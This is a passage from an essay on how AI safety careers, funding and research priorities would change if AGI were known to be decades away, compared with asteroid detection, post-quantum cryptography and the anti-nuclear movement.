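Barnett and Erdil's forecasts differed by a factor of two or three, yet they founded a company together. Erdil's forecast was also getting shorter when he left. In November 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job to take 40 years. Within about a year and a half he had halved that estimate, partly because AI companies' revenue was growing faster than he had predicted. If he was willing to speed up AI because he thought it was far off, he should have become less willing as his forecast shortened.

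A better explanation may be that Erdil's forecast and his career had a common cause. He expected AGI to take a long time because he thought AI lacked everyday abilities that nearly all people have, such as carrying out a plan and adapting it when something goes wrong. He and Barnett argued that these abilities are hard to reproduce, even though they look unimpressive, because evolution has had a very long time to perfect them in humans. The missing abilities were also a business opportunity, and Mechanize set out to produce training data for them.

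Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, thought AGI would probably need several more deep ideas about intelligence, each building on the last, and that very few people could come up with them. Adding more researchers would therefore hardly speed up progress. He also thought alignment was very hard. Someone with these views will naturally want there to be more exceptional thinkers.

The two men also disagreed about the danger, which alone could explain why one wanted to speed up AI and the other wanted to stop it from killing everyone. Evidence that an expected date caused such a choice would have to come from someone whose forecast moved by decades while their views on the danger and on what AI still lacked stayed the same. Such a person may be almost impossible to find, because people usually change their forecasts after changing their minds about what AI lacks.

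### Six years of training

The date matters more clearly when someone already committed to AI safety is choosing between kinds of work. The table gives a rough judgement of how the main kinds compare for two possible dates.

| Kind of work | If AGI is 3 years away | If AGI is 30 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety policy inside an AI company | Among the most useful | Useful only if that company or its habits last |
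| Experiments on existing models | Likely to apply to AGI | May not apply to AGI |
| US government policy | Useful | Useful, though governments will change |
| Policy in China and in middle-sized powers | Mostly too slow | Much more useful |
| Doctorates, new institutes, growing the field | Mostly too slow | Decades of benefit |
| Foundational research | Useful if AI can finish it | People may have time to finish it |

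The case for working at an AI company is stronger if AGI is near. An adviser who persuades a leading AI company to adopt a safeguard in 2026 may directly affect the first AGI if it arrives in 2029. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist thirty years ago, and there is no particular reason to think they will be the leading AI companies thirty years from now.

Whether a job or a doctorate leads to more useful work depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose one graduate joins a safety team at once and does one unit of useful work a year. Another spends six years on a doctorate, contributes nothing until she finishes, and then does two units a year. The second catches up after 12 years, when each has done 12 units. If AGI takes 30 years, the second will have done 48 units and the first 30.

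Now suppose they give even odds to AGI in 5 years and AGI in 30. His expected total is 17.5 units and hers is 24, because her large advantage in the late case outweighs getting nothing done in the early one. On these numbers, the doctorate is the better choice even with a fairly high chance of early AGI. The two options break even if a year of work before an early AGI is worth 3.6 times as much as a year before a late one. If it is worth ten times as much, his total rises to 40 while hers stays at 24, and the doctorate becomes the worse choice.

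Someone who thinks early work has high leverage should choose a job over a doctorate as long as AGI might arrive early, and the doctorate once she knows it won't. Her concern about AI risk could stay the same. Learning that AGI is decades away would also help people in their twenties more than people near the top of their careers. A 24-year-old would have time to become a professor or a senior official before AGI arrives, whereas a 55-year-old with access to ministers would have retired by then.

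### Dealing with the early case first

Some people argue that the field should concentrate on early dates even if late ones are equally likely, because it can prepare for late dates after the early ones pass, but not the reverse. For example, suppose 100 researchers think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 30. If they spend the first 10 years entirely on the early case, they put 1,000 person-years into it, and if AGI doesn't come, they still have 2,000 for the late case. Splitting their time equally from the start would put only 500 into the early case.

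That makes sense for work that people can postpone, but a project that takes 25 years can't begin in year 10 and finish by year 30. Forethought's note on leverage makes both points. A research community formed to deal with an early AGI could later turn to other problems, but some work for late dates loses value if nobody starts it now. Movements, treaties and academic fields seem the clearest examples, since they tend to grow gradually and more money can't always speed them up.

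If researchers knew that AGI was at least thirty years away, they would not need to prepare first for the possibility that it arrives soon. Those who had postponed slow projects for this reason could start them, without having changed their minds about how valuable the projects were.

### How slow projects go without money

Benson-Tilsen noticed that donors could neglect slow projects even if they all had the right forecast. Suppose five funders agree that AGI has a 60% chance of coming early and a 40% chance of coming late, and each can pay for one project. Fast projects help only if AGI comes early, and slow ones only if it comes late. The best project of either kind would do 10 units of good if AGI came at the time it was meant for, and each further project of that kind would do 2 units less than the one before, because the most useful work would already be under way.

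| Project | Good done in its own case | Expected good if fast (60%) | Expected good if slow (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Third | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If each funder backs the best remaining project for the most likely date, together they fund all five fast projects and expect 18 units of good. The slow projects get nothing, although the best of them is worth more than three times as much as the last fast project. If the funders instead compared every project with what the others were already funding, they would choose three fast projects and two slow ones and expect 21.6 units, 20% more for the same money.

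Benson-Tilsen thinks the shortage of slow projects reinforces itself. People don't design them because they don't expect to get funding, and funders don't mind the lack of good slow proposals because they expect AGI soon. He also thinks the shared forecast is often wrong, because people defer to one another and then count each other's agreement as evidence.

A single large funder should find this mistake easier to avoid, because it can see the whole list. AI safety has such a funder in Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In late 2025 Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reported that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. But when one funder dominates, its forecast matters a great deal, and Transformer raised the concern that research was gathering in a few small clusters instead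 of diversifying.

If everyone suddenly learned that AGI was forty years away, donors would probably look for long-term projects and find few that were ready. Some money might go unspent for several years while people worked out what to propose. Meanwhile, researchers on short grants could lose their jobs, even if funders cared as much about AI risk as before.

### Leaving the rest to AI

A researcher with a slow project can also argue that the work wouldn't be wasted if AGI came early, because AI could finish it. Kidd gave this reason for welcoming someone who expects AGI in 2063. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people will be better able to direct AI's research if they already understand the subject. A theory of how an agent should make decisions might need decades of human work, but a clear statement of the problem and a few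 partial results could be enough to show an AI where to start. Without them, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters.

This would make foundational research much less date-dependent than it looks, since people could finish the work themselves if AGI came late.

One reader of Nesov's essay objected that somebody has to choose to run the research. If the heads of an AI company don't respect a theory, the company's AIs may never work on it, so theorists might need to spend more of their time becoming credible. Another reader thought this overstated the leaders' importance, because companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and anyone can put those models to work. The first reader answered that the companies would still own most of the computing power and might keep it for their own projects once AI could do research by itself.

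Others questioned the size of the benefit. A commenter guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing models or policy. A mistaken theory could also lead the AI in the wrong direction. The commenter suspected some motivated reasoning too, since people who have spent years on theory would like to hear that it will keep its value. Another objected that the AI doing the research might itself be untrustworthy.

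The factor of ten is only a guess, but it is compatible with Nesov's argument, because a project can lose most of its value and still be worth finishing. It suggests that many theorists give up a lot to stay in theory while they expect AGI soon. They would not have to make that sacrifice if AGI were known to be decades away, although someone who enjoys stating problems more than solving them might prefer the earlier date.

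### What researchers expected, and what they thought others expected

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They found almost all of the respondents through LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

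The survey asked people whether they agreed with each of several statements, and then whether they thought the alignment community agreed. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they tended to think their colleagues did. Berg and colleagues found the same pattern for superintelligence.

The respondents may have been picturing the community's best-known members, whose forecasts were often much shorter than average. People with dramatic forecasts also have more to write about than people who think AGI is probably more than five years away, so regular readers of the forum could easily get the wrong impression. Respondents may also have been cautious in giving their own forecasts, though it is hard to see why they would do that in an anonymised survey and not when describing everyone else's.

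The mistake could affect what people work on. A student who privately expects AGI in fifteen years, but believes her future employers expect it in four, has good reason to choose a project that produces results within months. If enough people do this, the field will do more quick work than its members' own forecasts justify. Its members may also overestimate how much motivation in AI safety depends on an early date, because they see colleagues hurrying and assume it's because those colleagues expect AGI soon.

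Benson-Tilsen had a similar worry a year earlier. He thought people were failing to separate the belief that AGI is coming soon from the resolve to work together to prevent a catastrophe. When people conflate the two, a researcher who says AGI is probably forty years away can sound as if she is giving up. If news convinced everyone at once that AGI was decades away, she could at least say so without seeming disloyal.

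The survey is more than two and a half years old, and expected dates for AGI have since moved earlier. The same two questions are worth asking again. The gap could have closed, either because people learned what their colleagues thought or because they adopted the views they had wrongly attributed to those colleagues.

Asked which research looked promising, respondents were most excited about testing models for dangerous abilities and about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and least excited about theory. They predicted their colleagues' views accurately on this question. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the first two because they offer visible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. AE Studio has an interest in this explanation, since it pursues neglected approaches that it would class with the unpopular theory. But if they are right,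 researchers wouldn't necessarily all return to theory if they expected AGI later, because most respondents already thought they had more than five years and still preferred quick results.

### A young field

Most of AE Studio's respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Rapid growth is enough to explain this, without assuming that early dates attract people who can switch careers quickly and put off those who would need years to do so. If a field grows by 40% a year, roughly the rate estimated for AI safety between 2022 and 2025, and 10% of its members leave each year, then 41% of the people in it will have been there for at least two years (0.9² / 1.4²), almost exactly the share in the survey.

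With the same attrition and no growth, the figure would be 81%. So a field that stopped growing because AGI was decades away would become much more experienced within a few years, even if nobody older wanted to join. It would probably also have fewer openings for newcomers and more people who remembered which ideas had failed.

The mix of personalities in the field might change more slowly. The survey found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings. Berg and colleagues suggest that this may be part of what interests people in AI safety. If so, a late date for AGI might attract calmer recruits. The researchers surveyed also scored higher for openness and conscientiousness, which seem useful for working on a problem that takes thirty years.

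### Outside the universities

Much AI safety research happens in companies and nonprofits, partly because universities are slow. People can run AI experiments quickly, while in some sciences publishable results can take an entire six-year doctorate, according to an article in Transformer. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, said Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety group Apollo Research. He compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs another research group, said that people who expect AGI within two years might feel "we need to be kicking into action" and see writing papers as standing around.

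An early date can't be the whole explanation, because universities have other disadvantages. The average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and companies keep the details of theirs private. David Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees have little more access than academics do. Peer review in computer science is also working badly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

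Krueger also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and didn't want to. Of these reasons, only being busy has much to do with when AGI arrives. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to, for example, might keep to the same small circle even if AGI were decades away.

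Skipping peer review saves time but makes mistakes more likely to survive. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't follow mainstream research. Someone who expects AGI in two years may reasonably accept that waste. Over thirty years, a field that kept repeating earlier work would lose far more time than it saved by skipping peer review.

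### The likely mix if AGI were decades away

These are inferences, since nobody has seen the field react to such news. Universities would probably gain the most. Doctorates would make sense again, a three-month wait for a conference would hardly matter, and a professor hired in 2030 could train several generations of students before AGI arrived. Foundational research would grow from a small base, though perhaps less than its supporters hope, because many researchers like quick results and would still need publications to get jobs. Policy work would spread from Washington and the AI companies to more countries, and some of it would become ordinary diplomacy.

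Fewer people would take safety jobs at AI companies to influence AGI. The jobs would remain as long as customers and governments wanted reliable products. The people in them might resemble safety engineers in other industries, who can be very good at their work without having a view on existential risk.

Some researchers would probably follow Erdil and Barnett into building AI. The strongest objection to Mechanize is that it could bring a dangerous AGI closer. If everyone knew that AGI was at least forty years away, they would also know that no company was going to bring it much closer than that. Kulveit's worry that people will gradually lose their influence would remain, but an engineer with a good job offer would find that risk much easier to accept with AGI so far away.

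## Three fields that prepare for distant or fading dangers

People in other fields work on dangers that may be decades away, or that most of the public has stopped worrying about. Astronomers look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Cryptographers protect data against quantum computers, which were little more than a theory when the work began. Both groups have carried on for decades without much public alarm, but campaigners against nuclear weapons mostly stopped when the danger seemed to recede. Four conditions probably explain much of the difference: how certain people are that the danger is real, whether they can see their own progress, whether they can get long-term jobs, and whether the work has other uses in the meantime.

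### A search with a legal deadline

Russell's imagined asteroid is due in 2067, but according to NASA, no known asteroid more than 140 metres across has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years. NASA estimates that about 25,000 objects of at least that size come near the Earth's orbit. The American Scholar's *Asteroid Hunters* reports that astronomers have found 11,209 of them, so the danger comes from the roughly 14,000 they have not found.

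A comet hit Jupiter in July 1994, causing something close to alarm, and *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) says the collision did a lot to get a search programme started. Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. NASA couldn't afford a new network of telescopes, so astronomers refurbished old, little-used ones. They reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late.

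None of the asteroids they found threatened the Earth. A field that depended on fear might have shrunk after such good news, but NASA's yearly spending on the search rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Congress had already set a harder target in 2005, giving NASA 15 years to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across. (The field also got a reminder in 2013, when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people.)

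NASA missed the second deadline badly. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimates that astronomers had found 24% of these objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% around the end of 2047. Mainzer told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025) that nobody had yet deployed telescopes sensitive enough for the job. She leads NEO Surveyor, a space telescope mission meant to fix this. The inspector general also blames a lack of funding.

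Missing the deadline did the field little harm. In 2022 Congress told NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to report every year until it reached the 90% goal. NASA's deadline was for finishing a job, so missing it was a reason to do more. But when AGI doesn't arrive by a predicted date, critics can argue that safety work was never needed.

A legal mandate doesn't guarantee funding. In 2022 the Biden administration thought the telescope could wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay* (2022). The project received $90 million for the 2023 fiscal year instead of the $174 million it needed. Shortfalls like this delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

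But supporters can cite the mandate when they argue for funding. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, though it still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. Four senators asked for $320 million in a letter that began with the two congressional mandates (Office of Senator Kelly, 2025). Congress settled on $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The mandate can't fully explain why the administration kept the telescope, since the 2026 proposal also kept a mission to Saturn's moon Titan that has no such mandate. The administration then proposed a 46% cut for 2027 (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). Work on the telescope continued, and in October NASA (2026) announced that its sunshade was ready.

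Very few people run this effort. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, set up in 2016, has averaged about four and a half full-time equivalents, close to the size of MIRI's salaried staff in 2011. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant. But its search programme had $41 million to spend that year, and much of that supports observatories and research teams elsewhere, whose staff have jobs to do whether or not people fear asteroids.

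They also have routines for frightening news. In 1998, after astronomers asked colleagues for more observations of an asteroid called 1997 XF11, news outlets suggested that the Earth was doomed. Better calculations soon showed that the Earth had never been in danger, according to EarthSky. NASA has since required its planetary defence office to send out a notification if an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. An asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, for a possible impact in 2032. By the end of February further observations had made the chance negligible, but this gave the office's staff no reason to feel foolish or to leave. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* called the episode an "invaluable opportunity" to test its procedures.

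Some of the equipment has other uses. Landis and colleagues describe an infrared telescope in Hawaii that spends about half its time on astronomy outside the solar system. The first of two Pan-STARRS telescopes there spent four years on a general survey of the sky before switching entirely to asteroids in 2014.

AI safety researchers have much less to measure than astronomers, who can calculate an asteroid's path a century ahead and estimate what share of asteroids they have yet to find. In 2022 NASA also tested a defence by crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos, which changed its orbit. Safety researchers can't test a safeguard on a superintelligence, because none exists. Unlike astronomers, they also have to contend with companies racing to build more powerful systems.

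People who search for asteroids also don't know that the danger is distant. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, said a dangerous asteroid would certainly hit one day if nobody acted. "It may be tomorrow and it may be 100 years from now," he told ABC News (*Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress*, 2026). His position resembles that of a safety researcher who thinks AGI will probably come late but could come soon. A closer test of motivation will come if the NEO Surveyor telescope finds nearly all the remaining objects and none is a threat. NASA hopes to complete the survey within 10 to 12 years of the telescope starting work, and its budget projections already show a large drop in planetary defence funding after 2027.

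### Secrets that a future computer could read

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break the encryption that protected most private communication online. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number.

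Shor's algorithm finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four long. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, and these factors are the two primes. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern, but a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

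Nobody had such a machine. According to SecurityWeek, experts understood the danger from the 1990s, but it remained "theoretical knowledge". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) didn't ask for replacements until 2016, 22 years after Shor's discovery. It received proposals from 82 teams with members in 25 countries. NIST chose four algorithms in 2022 and published final standards for three of them in August 2024, according to Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards*.

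The most persuasive reason to start early was that spies could record encrypted messages immediately and read them once they had a quantum computer. The recorded data may remain sensitive for many years, as the encyclopedia article *Post-quantum cryptography* notes. Secrets that had to last for decades could therefore already be at risk, even if the computer was decades away.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple sum. If the years that data must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until a suitable quantum computer exists, some secrets will get out. If a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years, the replacement takes 10 years, and the computer is 30 years away, the total is 35 and the hospital is already five years late. Records it sends in the last five years of the replacement will still be sensitive when someone can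 decrypt them. If the computer is 50 years away, the hospital can wait 15 years to start. Interception brings the deadline forward by 25 years in both cases, but the deadline still depends on when the computer arrives.

This argument applies only to encryption, which one of the three standards covers. The other two cover digital signatures, which show that a message came from its claimed sender. An attacker needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so an old recording is much less useful. The main reason to replace signatures early is that replacing them is slow. NIST encouraged administrators to start at once "because full integration will take time", according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Officially Announces Release of First 3 Finalized Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024).

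Many of the people doing this research would probably have been cryptographers anyway. One of the new signature methods builds on ideas from the 1970s, before anyone knew that quantum computers threatened encryption. That fits Shlegeris's suspicion that cryptographers took up the subject because they enjoy hard theoretical problems. Some worked for universities and others for companies such as IBM, which helped develop two of the three standards. They could publish papers and build careers without waiting for a quantum computer.

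They also got rapid feedback from people trying to break their proposals. In July 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium announced that they could break a promising candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The method behind it had survived for more than ten years. The news must have been hard on SIKE's designers, but it showed the whole field that the scheme was insecure. In foundational AI safety research, a mistaken theory can last much longer because nobody has a system to test it on.

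Cryptographers also knew what they were defending against, because Shor had described the attack in mathematical detail. Criticizing early AI safety research, Barnett argues that nobody can describe AGI nearly as well before someone designs it.

AI safety has no close equivalent of the recorded message either, because an AGI that arrives in 2066 can't take over the world in 2026. The second number in Mosca's sum, the time needed to prepare, applies more easily, since Krueger thinks international coordination on AI will take decades. If it took 30 years and AGI were 40 years away, diplomats could wait ten years before starting. In cryptography, having to keep a message secret for 25 years would rule out that wait, but a treaty has no similar requirement.

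### Campaigners who stopped and strategists who stayed

The movement against nuclear weapons was far larger than AI safety has ever been, and it shrank very quickly. At its height, the annual march of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In the United States, a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. Much of the American campaign opposed nuclear tests, which had put radioactive material into rain, wheat and milk.

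In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) shows how fast American concern then fell. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16% did so by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

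The weapons had not become less dangerous. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before. Both superpowers later built more destructive missiles. Boyer concedes that people had some reason to relax, because relations between the superpowers had improved and war had become less likely. But he thinks treaties also gave a misleading impression of progress. The sociologist David Meyer argues more generally that an issue's visibility is not necessarily connected to its urgency.

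Boyer gives four other reasons for the decline. Nuclear weapons became less vivid when the tests moved underground. Publicity about cheap nuclear power made atomic energy seem less threatening. Nuclear strategy grew so technical that ordinary people felt unable to argue about it, and deterrence theory reassured them that neither side would attack. The Vietnam War gave activists a more immediate cause. Peace Magazine adds that some campaigners were exhausted after a decade of work.

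The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, so the war can't explain the start of the decline. The treaty probably caused much of the decline by itself, but the war made it much harder for the movement to recover. In a 1969 poll, Americans were asked to name the country's two or three most important problems, and 63% mentioned Vietnam while 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

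Many of the activists had moved to other causes rather than become apathetic. A student group at the University of Wisconsin, founded in 1962 to oppose nuclear testing, dropped the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. SANE's board put disarmament ninth on a long agenda in July 1966 and noted that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. If AGI were known to be decades away, some people in AI safety would presumably switch to working on pandemics or the harm that existing AI is doing.

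Specialists with salaries, offices and colleagues kept working on nuclear weapons throughout these years. During the 1960s, civilian strategists at universities and research organisations such as RAND built careers on military contracts. When the government proposed a missile defence system late in the decade, the public had largely stopped paying attention, and mainly strategists, columnists and a few arms-control experts debated the plan.

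Many of these strategists, though, worked for the armed forces on how to deter an attack or fight a war, and most weren't trying to abolish nuclear weapons. Their contracts kept them thinking about the danger, but the military decided which questions they worked on. If AGI were a long way off, AI companies might likewise keep their safety teams for decades but gradually give them work that has more to do with customers than with human survival.

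The movement revived in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine attributes this to contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of Cold War tension. In June 1982 a rally in New York to stop the arms race drew perhaps a million people. So a movement can shrink for fifteen years and then grow enormously within a few years once people feel threatened again. AI safety might recover too if forecasts moved AGI closer after a long delay, but only some of its work could catch up. A march takes a few months to prepare, whereas Steinhardt guessed that the conceptual problems in alignment would take 10 to 30 years.

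Evidence about the decline after the Cold War is thinner. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* describes a long period of public apathy after the campaigns of the 1980s and compares it with the one Boyer studied. People had a better reason to relax this time, since the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced that it would stop funding the field. But this was thirty years after the Cold War ended, and an evaluation had found little prospect of the foundation reaching its main goal, so the decision is better evidence that funders need to see progress than that they leave when a danger recedes.

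The 1960s are the weakest comparison with AI safety. Campaigners had fought for the test ban, so they could go home feeling that they had achieved something. News that AGI was decades away would be a relief, but researchers couldn't take credit for it. Most of the marchers were also volunteers, whereas most people in AI safety live on salaries or grants. The marchers' decline is probably a better guide to what would happen to PauseAI's supporters, small donors and readers of online forums than to what a researcher at Anthropic would do.

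### AI safety on the same four conditions

The table compares the three fields with AI safety as it might look if everyone knew that AGI was decades away.

| Condition | Planetary defence | Post-quantum cryptography | Anti-nuclear movement | AI safety with a late AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty of the danger | Certain in the long run | Attack proven on paper | Weapons exist, but people disagree about the risk of war | Experts disagree |
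| Feedback on progress | Share of asteroids found | Proposals that survive attack | Occasional treaties | Good for experiments, poor for theory |
| Stable employers | NASA and observatories | Universities, companies and governments | Few for campaigners, many for strategists | Companies and donors, whose plans may change |
| Present-day uses | Other astronomy | Protecting long-lived secrets | Few | More reliable AI |

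The danger is probably less certain in AI safety than in the other fields, and learning the date of AGI wouldn't make it much more certain. Many of the AI researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 expected AGI but rejected the arguments that it would be dangerous. Astronomers already agree that asteroids sometimes hit planets, so those who want funding don't have to start by persuading their colleagues of it.

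Feedback may be easier to improve. Congress can check NASA's figure every year, and even an official who knows nothing about orbits can see that 45% is short of the 90% target. MIRI once scored its own progress on a five-point scale, but outsiders could not tell whether a 4 was deserved. A government could ask for something more concrete, such as the share of known dangerous behaviours that independent testers can detect in a new model. This measure would still miss behaviours that nobody had thought of, and it could pull people away from theory, where progress is harder to measure.

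AI safety's strongest point is its present-day uses. Companies will want AI that follows instructions and doesn't deceive their customers, however far off AGI is. Critch worried that ordinary safety work would crowd out work on extinction, and planetary defence has had a similar problem. NASA's inspector general reports that the agency's scientists have tended to favour curiosity-driven research, which left planetary defence short of money and staff. In 2023 an internal NASA office drafted a study of the problem, but NASA never released it because officials expected senior managers to object.

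Employers seem especially important for keeping people at work. The strategists were no more certain about nuclear war than the campaigners, and their feedback was not much better, since nobody could test a theory of deterrence without risking the war it was meant to prevent. Yet they stayed, while many of the campaigners left. The groups' different goals may also explain this, since a strategist could regard an uneventful year as success. There is also a selection effect, since planetary defence and post-quantum cryptography are well known partly because they lasted. A field that had good employers but lost them after a few years would be much harder to find.

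The organizations that employ AI safety researchers have more money than NASA's asteroid office, but they have made weaker commitments. Congress has kept the same asteroid target in law since 2005, under four presidents and even after NASA missed the deadline. An AI company can quickly close a safety team, and a foundation can change its strategy at its next board meeting. Government institutes for AI safety come closest to the NASA model, though few have a legal duty to reach a specific goal by a set year.
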